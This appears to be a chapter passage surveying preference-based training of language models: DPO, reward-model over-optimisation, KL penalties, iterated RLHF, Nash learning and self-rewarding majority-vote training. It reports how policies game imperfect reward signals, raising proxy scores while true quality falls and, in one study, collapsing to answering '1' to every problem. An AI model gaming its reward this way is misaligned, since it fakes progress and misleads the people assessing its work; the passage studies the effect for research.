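Both trained policies make the preferred answer five times as likely as the rejected one. But the second gives the preferred answer less often than it did before training, and it nearly always writes something no rater has seen. The file therefore doesn't show whether those new answers are good.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked how likely their policies were to write the preferred answers in the stored data. The probability fell in all their experiments, most of all when they trained on stored answers. One plausible reason is that the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt often share words and style, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. Tang and colleagues note that the size of the fall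 depends on the dataset, and that other researchers found a smaller one.

A falling probability doesn't mean training has failed, because the unjudged answers may be better than both judged ones. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. They also recommend keeping the data close to the policy by first training the starting model on the preferred answers if it didn't write the stored ones.

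When the file holds a single choice for each pair, the loss also keeps falling however large the gap between the two answers gets, even if four out of ten raters would have chosen the other answer. A related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a target size for the gap and penalises overshooting it.

### Optimising against a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model can at least score the policy's current answers. But as those answers move away from the ones the reward model was trained on, the policy's score can keep rising while its answers get worse, as happened with the Atari agents that Leike and colleagues described. This is called *over-optimisation*.

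In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored the policies with the gold model.

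The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, letters that already have other meanings here.) The starting policy scores 0 by definition. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, numbers chosen only for illustration, the curve runs as follows:

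| KL divergence | 1 | 16 | 55 | 225 | 403 | 625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.90 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 1.31 | 0 | −1.64 |

Under the formula, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level when d is 2.72 times as large, which means 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before training. The formula probably doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

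Gao and colleagues also tested *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n attempts. The curve for this method is d(a − bd). They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n = 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to existing results.

Two kinds of error in the reward model help explain the shape. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because noise accounts for half of the excess. True quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if there is a second kind of error. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after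 extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to cause most of the decline.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers found no clear rule for the effect of more data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap. A larger policy started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

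DPO has the same problem without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for one exact formula.

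The labelling rule stayed the same in all these experiments, so training had a fixed target, but that target was wrong for the answers the policy ended up writing.

### What the KL penalty can prevent

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in search of a higher score. If training fully maximises reward minus the penalty, the resulting policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

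where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. An answer that scores one point more than another has its relative probability multiplied by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 with β = 1, but about 22,000 with β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets a small scoring error take over the policy's output.

The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects better quality or a mistake by the reward model. The penalty restrains good and bad changes alike and doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

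When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, a policy's gold score depended only on its KL divergence from the starting model, not on the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and it concerns average scores. A penalty can still help keep text coherent, as it did in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues.

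Developers then have to decide how strong to make the penalty, or when to stop. They can't rely on the reward model's own score for this, since it keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. They need another check, such as a fresh batch of human judgements.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of danger. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward that still add a lot of KL divergence, while a tiny but well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Best-of-n sampling peaked at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, so a limit that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another.

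### New answers judged by an old standard

A frozen judge adds no human information beyond the labels it was trained on, so it's not obvious that having the policy write new answers for it to judge should beat training directly on the stored labels. Tang and colleagues tested this by comparing *offline* training, which used pairs of answers from a stored dataset, with *online* training, which used pairs written by the current policy. Both used the IPO loss.

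The experiments used four datasets, covering summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the data in place of human raters. Offline policies learned directly from these labels, while online policies learned from a smaller preference model fitted to the same labels. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

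Both online and offline training over-optimised, but the online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. More careful tuning of online training is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

To find the cause, they saved every pair from an online run and used the recording to train a fresh policy. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets, although the answers and labels were the same. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. It seems to matter that the policy learns about an answer around the time it is likely to write it.

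Better answers didn't close the gap either. When the stored pairs came from a fully trained online policy, offline training produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model. It did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, because the comparisons then included answers the policy was likely to write at the start of training.

The two methods also produced policies with different skills. When used as judges, the offline policies picked the preferred answer in 60 to 70 per cent of the stored pairs, while the online policies did so in less than half. Yet the online policies wrote better answers, so being better at judging stored answers doesn't necessarily make a policy better at writing new ones.

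However, the shuffled recording came close to online training on the Chatbot Arena data, and on the other datasets when Tang and colleagues switched to a simpler loss that just imitates the better of two answers. The order of the data may therefore matter most for losses that make rejected answers less likely. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies got larger. The researchers also cite work by Tajwar and colleagues on cases where online training has no clear advantage, such as when the stored data already contains the answers the reward model scores highest.

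None of the experiments used the best models of the time, and all of them used a preference model in place of the raters. They still show that making labels depend on the policy through sampling can help even when the preference model stays fixed, much as DAgger helps a learner by labelling the situations it reaches.

### Asking people again

During online training, a frozen judge still gets less accurate as the policy changes, and the remedy is to collect new labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model's accuracy fell steadily during online training.

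In Christiano and colleagues' normal method, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the policy trained. They halved the rate of label requests each time the total amount of experience doubled. They also tested a variant in which they collected every comparison at the beginning, before the policy had learned much.

This variant performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the early reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. The agent's early games presumably contained many lost points and few well-earned ones.

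The labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Because this rule was fixed, the result can't be due to raters adapting to the learner. New labels helped because they covered new behaviour.

The most detailed study of repeated labelling for language models is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then fitted a proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

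They compared options for three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | The latest round, all rounds, or a sample of constant size from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original starting model, the previous policy, or a point in between | The original starting model was safest |

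In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high KL divergences, whichever comparisons they used.

Comparing the data options helps separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of more data. A reward model trained only on the latest round used 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round 1, but the answers came from a more advanced policy. Its large improvement over round 1 therefore came from the fresh answers. Training on all rounds improved results further, but it also increased the data to 4,000 comparisons by round 4. A constant-size sample of old and new answers did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the amount of data probably explains most of the further gain. Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that reward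 models needed about 2,000 comparisons to learn much at all supports this explanation.

Continuing from the previous policy was risky because a policy that had over-optimised in an early round carried the damage forward, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Starting partway between the previous policy and the model it was trained from allowed steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the original model removes the effects of over-optimisation but also discards useful progress.

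With the larger reward models, taking the average or lowest score from all rounds worked nearly as well as pooling the data. But combining scores this way requires running every old reward model during training.

The gains shrank with each round and levelled off after about three. A small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every option. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns on paper. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the constants a and b stay the same, their formula gives

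R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. With b = 0.3 and d = 7.39, going from one round to two adds 1.54 points, and the next 1.54 takes two more rounds. Wolf and colleagues' results look similar but don't test this formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas their best policies restarted every time.

Wolf and colleagues apply the theory of Perdomo and colleagues to these rounds. A stable point would be a reward model that stays the same after a policy is trained against it and raters judge the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can break the conditions for convergence, because a small change in the reward model may cause a large change in the data. With a weak penalty, a policy may almost always give an answer that scores 7.0 and almost never one that scores 6.9. A change of 0.2 in one score can then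 make the policy switch to the other answer.

A stable reward model can still be over-optimised, though they suggest it would not be. If the reward model underrates an excellent answer so badly that the policy never writes it, no new comparison will include that answer, so retraining can leave the mistake in place. Stability shows only that the reward model fits the answers the policy gives. Keeping older comparisons, which cover a wider range of answers, offers some protection.

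### Why comparisons help when standards move

The gold model's standard was fixed in these studies, but human raters may change theirs, as the people who trained the virtual dog did. Asking people to compare two answers removes one common form of this problem.

Suppose that a rater thinks of one answer as worth 7 points and another as worth 6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater prefers the better answer 73 per cent of the time. Months later, the policy has improved and the rater has become stricter, taking 2 points off everything. The answers are now worth 5 and 4, and the probability is still 73 per cent. If c is any shift that applies to both answers,

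(r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂

Developers can therefore safely pool comparisons from the two periods.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same comparisons if their difference depends only on the prompt. Two such functions also lead to the same best policy, because the policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt.

Single thumbs-up ratings don't have this protection. Suppose that a rater gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(r − c), where r is the answer's worth and c is the rater's current standard:

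| Answer | Worth | Standard at the time | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rated in the first week | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| B, rated in the tenth week | 8 | 8 | 50% |

A model fitted to the pooled ratings would rank A above B, although the rater would choose B over A 73 per cent of the time if shown both. In the first week, B would have received a thumbs-up 88 per cent of the time. The ratings are misleading only because they come from different weeks and the file doesn't record the standard.

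Comparisons fail in a similar way when the change affects the two answers differently. A rater who has grown tired of bullet points might take 2 points off bulleted answers only. A bulleted answer worth 7 then drops to 5, and its chance of beating a plain answer worth 6 falls from 73 to 27 per cent. A fatigued rater who notices only half of any difference would still usually choose the better answer, but 62 per cent of the time instead of 73, so the reward model would underestimate the gap between the two answers.

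Comparisons discard whatever the two answers' scores have in common, so they can't show whether both answers are good or both are terrible. Adding the same amount to each score wouldn't change the comparison. A team that wants to know whether any answer is acceptable has to ask something other than which answer is better.

Comparisons can also help when the standard is fixed. Christiano and colleagues tested this by having a program supply either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

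### When the fitted reward depends on who wrote the answers

A reward model can also depend on the policy when every rater follows a fixed rule, even with unlimited data. This happens if no single scale of scores fits the raters' choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then change with the mix of answers in the data.

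The simplest example is a cycle. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the data leave out one answer, the other two fit the formula perfectly, with a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With all three present, the best fit gives each answer the right average chance of winning against the answers in the data, but it can't get every pair right:

| Answers in the data | Fitted scores | Favourite |
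|---|---|---|
| A and B, without C | A is 0.85 above B | A |
| B and C, without A | B is 0.85 above C | B |
| A and C, without B | C is 0.85 above A | C |
| All three equally often | All equal | None |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | C is 0.58 above A, and A is 0.58 above B | C |

Each answer is the best or the worst depending on which one is missing. The last row is closer to what a real policy might produce. In that row, the fitted scores imply that C beats B 76 per cent of the time, although raters prefer B to C. The reward model gets this pair wrong because the data contain so few examples of it.

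Repeated rounds of RLHF could therefore cycle. A policy that mostly writes A leads to a reward model that scores C highest. Once the policy moves to C, the next reward model scores B highest, and the one after that scores A highest. This happens even though each reward model is the best fit to its data and the raters haven't changed. Pooling the data from all rounds would bring the scores closer together, but a policy that always picks whichever scores highest could still switch whenever the ranking changed.

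Such cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. One ranks the answers C > A > B, another B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each person labels a third of the data, the combined labels form a cycle with majorities of 67 per cent. Whether individual people also have circular preferences is an old and unsettled question.

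Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. If the model is flexible enough and has enough data, its prediction for A and B is 70 per cent no matter how often C appears in the data. With limited data, it can still be inaccurate for pairs that the policy rarely produces.

A preference model gives no single score to maximise, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70 per cent of the time to one that always answers C, while a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent.

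The Nash policy is also more stable when the mix of raters changes. If the group of raters behind one ranking is slightly smaller than the others, a fitted reward model scores one answer slightly higher than the rest, and a policy that maximises reward gives that answer every time. A small change in who labels the data can then switch which answer it gives, but would change the Nash policy's three probabilities only a little.

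Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the starting model. For a prompt x, the current policy writes y and the blend writes y′. The policy's parameters then move in proportion to

∇ log π(y | x) ( P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) )

where P is the preference model's prediction and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The 1/2 is a baseline, since an answer beats an equal one half the time.

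The preference model stays fixed, but the reward for a single answer now depends on the policy's current behaviour. While the policy mostly writes A, an answer of C does well against it. Once the policy mostly writes C, C gets a low reward and B does well. This is dependence through the standard, with software making the comparison a coach would make. No baseline can cancel this dependence because it changes which answer is best, unlike a coach who becomes stricter about everything.

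Learning can still converge, because the algorithm accounts for this dependence. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the KL divergence from the solution of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With τ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 0.08. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. With some other methods, only the average of the policies converges, while the current policy keeps circling the solution.

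In a test on summaries, with a large language model as the judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat an ordinary RLHF policy 60 per cent of the time. A version trained only against the current policy won 49 per cent of the time, and one trained only against the frozen starting model won 15 per cent. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their approach is superior, because the two kinds of training used different judges and they hadn't tuned each method separately. But the 15 per cent result suggests that a standard of comparison can become less useful as the policy improves beyond it.

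## Training on labels the model produces itself

In Nash-MD, the current policy provides the standard of comparison, but a separate preference model judges the answers. Some methods use the policy as the judge too. These methods need no raters or reference answers, so they are attractive for unsolved problems, but no part of their training depends directly on whether an answer is right.

### Scores, votes and frozen copies

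Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write and judge. They wanted a judge that could improve during training, which a frozen reward model can't do. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, with instructions to act as a judge, scores them.
3. The system pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.
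4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model writes and judges in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues report that over three rounds the model got better at both answering prompts and judging answers. It then outranked Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares the answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods did poorly in mathematics, so it introduces a version in which the model judges each step of a solution.

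Most later work on mathematics replaces the score with a vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and calls this test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program takes the most frequent final answer as the label. The program then assigns rewards to 32 of these answers, 1 if an answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO uses the rewards to update the policy.

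Developers can also have a frozen copy of the starting model score or vote throughout training.

| Design | Source of the labels | When the judge changes | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | The model at the start of the round | Between rounds | Self-generated |
| Majority vote | The current policy | At every step | Self-generated |
| Frozen copy | The starting model | Never | Fixed, or dependent through sampling |

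Developers could store the votes of a frozen copy of the model in a file and use them as an answer key. The key may contain mistakes, but it doesn't change as the policy changes, so these labels are not self-generated in the strict sense.

With truly self-generated labels, the policy's parameters are also the trainer's state. Every update changes both, which makes the trainer a dynamical part of the system. It isn't an optimised part, because an answer earns credit for matching the current vote and none for shifting later votes. (Each answer does count towards the vote that judges it, but only as one of 64.)

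### How a vote reinforces the leading answer

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer to a maths problem 45 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent of the time and another wrong answer 25 per cent of the time. With enough samples, the first wrong answer wins the vote. If each round doubles that answer's weight, its probability rises from 0.45 to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.62, after one round.

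| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 2 | 77% | 13% | 11% |
| 3 | 87% | 7% | 6% |

If the right answer had started with 45 per cent, the same rule would have raised it to 62, 77 and 87 per cent.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the general formula. If the leading answer has probability p and training fully maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the new probability is

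p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Doubling corresponds to β = 1.44. The policy provably ends up always giving the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the lead and each step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and warns that the reward keeps rising even if the answer is wrong.

In this formula, the penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of each round, so the increases accumulate from round to round. A penalty that always measured distance from the original model would keep the wrong answer's probability from rising above 62 per cent, because training could double its original weight only once.

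Rewarding confidence has a similar effect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model that scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. With a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the current policy, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The three answers go from 45, 30 and 25 per cent to 57, 25 and 18, and then to 77, 15 and 7.

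According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vote can go wrong because the policy's most probable answer is wrong or because a small sample picks a different answer. In the example, where the most probable answer is wrong, the right answer becomes the label 28 per cent of the time with three samples and random tie-breaks, but less than 10 per cent of the time with 64 samples. Taking more samples therefore makes the label more reliable only if the policy's most probable answer is right. Otherwise, it makes a wrong label more likely.

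### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, using the majority vote among its own answers as the label for each problem. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 answers each. For all three sets, the model's peak accuracy on competition problems outside the training data was roughly double its starting accuracy. For two of the sets, this peak matched the accuracy reached by training with correct answers.

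The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. The accuracy of the model trained on its own labels peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the self-labeled model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1.

The training reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. A policy that always answers 1 gets the full reward on every problem because its answers always agree with each other. It is also a stable point, because every answer in a group gets the same reward and the update is zero. Any policy that gives each problem one fixed answer, right or wrong, is stable for the same reason.

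The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the leading answer to each problem stays the same, so it doesn't describe this collapse. By the theorem, if the vote were right on 70 per cent of problems at the start, accuracy would rise to 70 per cent and stay there. In the collapsed model, the number 1 had become the leading answer to almost every problem. One plausible explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for all problems. If 1 is a common guess on many hard problems, rewarding it there makes it more likely on others, until it wins the vote on those too.

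Shafayat and colleagues penalised distance from the original model, but with β = 0.001. At that strength, a reward of 1 can still multiply an answer's relative probability by e^1000, so the penalty could hardly restrain the policy.

Similar collapses occurred in later experiments with other models. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for five kinds of self-generated reward. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. How the model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Majority voting led to a more gradual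 decline.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several combinations of model and subject. Under long training, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, stayed stable when majority votes supplied the labels. With a reward for confidence, even that model collapsed after about 200 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that still reasoned correctly through a problem but gave 0 as its final answer, because training on majority votes had led its answers to agree on 0.

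### Training on a few problems

Models are less likely to collapse when trained on small sets of problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After training on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems. Shafayat and colleagues add that a model's answers to a small set of problems soon become consistent, after which the vote provides no further training signal.

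This helps to explain the good results of Zuo and colleagues, who trained on one test at a time. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and MATH-500 has 500. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are American maths competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
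| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Part of the improvement may have come from the trained model finishing more answers before the 3,072-token cutoff, rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose less, from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent.

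But the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also more accurate with a single answer than the original model was with a vote over 64 answers. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each problem, single answers could at most become as accurate as the original vote. So training on some problems must have taught the model something that helped it with others.

### Wrong labels that cancel out

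Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains partly to what they call lucky hits. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37 per cent of the problems, yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

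This figure can be high even when training strengthens only wrong answers. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up 17 per cent of the total, the right answer makes up 5 per cent, and the rest are scattered. Then 78 per cent of the answers get the correct reward, but training strengthens only the most common answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation by looking at whole batches of problems. In their measurements on three models, nearly all the change in a model's output on a problem came from the other problems in the batch, and less than 1 per cent came from the problem's own label. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

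Wrong labels do little harm if they push the parameters in unrelated directions. A hundred such pushes of length 1 add up to about 10, the square root of 100. If they all went the same way, they would add up to 100. Correct labels partly share a direction, presumably because different problems reward the same skills, so their combined effect grows faster than that of scattered errors.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the correct rewards for the same set of answers. They measured the cosine, adjusted for sampling noise, between the resulting update and the update from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

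| Rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |

The value of 1.01 reflects estimation error. In the last two rows, the longest right answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong answers gained a reward. This favoured short answers on every problem, so the errors didn't cancel. If the number 1 were a popular guess on many problems, it would be a shared error of this kind.

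Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, with 256 problems per step. The majority vote was initially wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But correct labels worked better over the whole run, raising MATH-500 accuracy by a vote over 64 answers from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for self-generated labels. Errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they may matter more in longer training, but the runs were too short to show what happens at 1,000 steps.

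### Frozen answer keys and other remedies

Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem and stored the results as labels. Training on these labels stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the correct update. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a long run, while Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates on a different model. Fixed labels could make each step less useful and still prevent the final collapse.

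Freezing the labels doesn't correct those that were wrong at the start. In the example, the frozen key would contain the answer that started at 45 per cent, and training would raise its share to 62 and 77 per cent as before. But if the answer 1 became popular on other problems, their labels wouldn't change to 1.

Another remedy is to train on easier problems. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model didn't collapse within three passes. They could select these problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most. But the model already earned a reward of about 0.9 on them, so it had little left to learn from the vote.

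Other methods set stricter conditions for trusting a vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. A threshold of 50 per cent would withhold the reward from the wrong answer with 45 per cent of the votes, but not from one with 70 per cent. *Co-rewarding* also has the model answer reworded versions of each question. It typically did better than plain voting, whether plain voting used the original questions, the reworded ones or both, so the extra questions alone don't explain the improvement. But if a model has the same misconception about every version of a question, its answers will still agree.

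*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote, which adds evidence from outside the model. If passing the check doubled an answer's weight and only the right answer passed, its 30 per cent of the vote would count as 60 and beat the wrong answer's 45.

### Estimating where training will settle

Even when such a loop settles, a team with limited data can only estimate where. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to calculate the uncertainty for models that influence their own training data. Let θₜ be the model after t rounds with unlimited data, and θ̂ₜ the model that a team gets from finite samples. With G for the retraining rule, the error in the next round is

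θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = [θ̂ₜ₊₁ − G(θ̂ₜ)] + [G(θ̂ₜ) − G(θₜ)]

The first bracket is the new sampling error. The second is the error inherited from earlier rounds, because a slightly wrong model produces slightly wrong data for the next one.

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for only the sampling error from the latest round. Suppose that a model has one parameter, that each round adds a sampling error with variance 1, and that 80 per cent of the previous error carries over. The variance of the total error then approaches 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or 2.78, and a 95 per cent interval would contain the true value only about 76 per cent of the time.

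To account for the inherited error, a team has to know how much the data change when the model changes. Gao, Wen and colleagues estimate this by changing the model slightly and comparing the resulting data. The team can then calculate confidence regions for the model after a given number of rounds and for the stable point. They tested the method on a router, a program that chooses which language model handles a request and so determines which responses it can later learn from. In that test, conventional confidence regions missed the stable point far too often.

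The theory requires a strongly convex loss and data that change smoothly with the model. A small router can meet these conditions, but a language model trained on majority votes can't, because its label changes abruptly when one answer overtakes another in the vote. Even a precise estimate of a stable point doesn't show that the model's answers there are correct, since the stable point could be a model that answers 1 to every question.

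### What people and outside checks supply

People still choose the problems, write the judge's instructions, and decide how a program extracts and counts the final answers and when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that having correct answers for 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to stop training close to the best point.

It is harder to decide when to stop training without correct answers. In He and colleagues' DAPO run, the training reward and the KL divergence both rose sharply when the model collapsed. But the reward also approached its maximum when they trained on AIME 2024, where accuracy held up, so a high reward alone isn't a reason to stop. They propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training with correct labels. They claim that this needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where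 fewer than 1 per cent of rewards are accurate, and measuring that accuracy requires an answer key.

People can also supply outside data. Hardt shows that mixing real data into each round can make a model's starting point irrelevant. For instance, if a model simply learns to reproduce a mixture of 20 per cent real data and 80 per cent of its own output, the starting model's influence falls to 11 per cent after ten rounds. The same share of outside data may not be enough when labels come from a vote, because a vote amplifies whichever answer leads. Suppose that 20 per cent of the training data in each round contains the right answer, and the rest follows the doubling rule from the example above. The wrong answer then keeps its lead and settles at 60 per cent. With 30 per cent outside data, the right answer takes the lead after the first round, and from then on the vote amplifies it.

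This threshold doesn't apply when a reliable checker labels the answers. If each round doubles the weight of the answer that passes, the right answer in the example rises from 30 per cent to 46, 63 and 77 over three rounds, even though it isn't the most common answer at first. As with unit tests, the policy affects the labels only by determining which answers are sampled.

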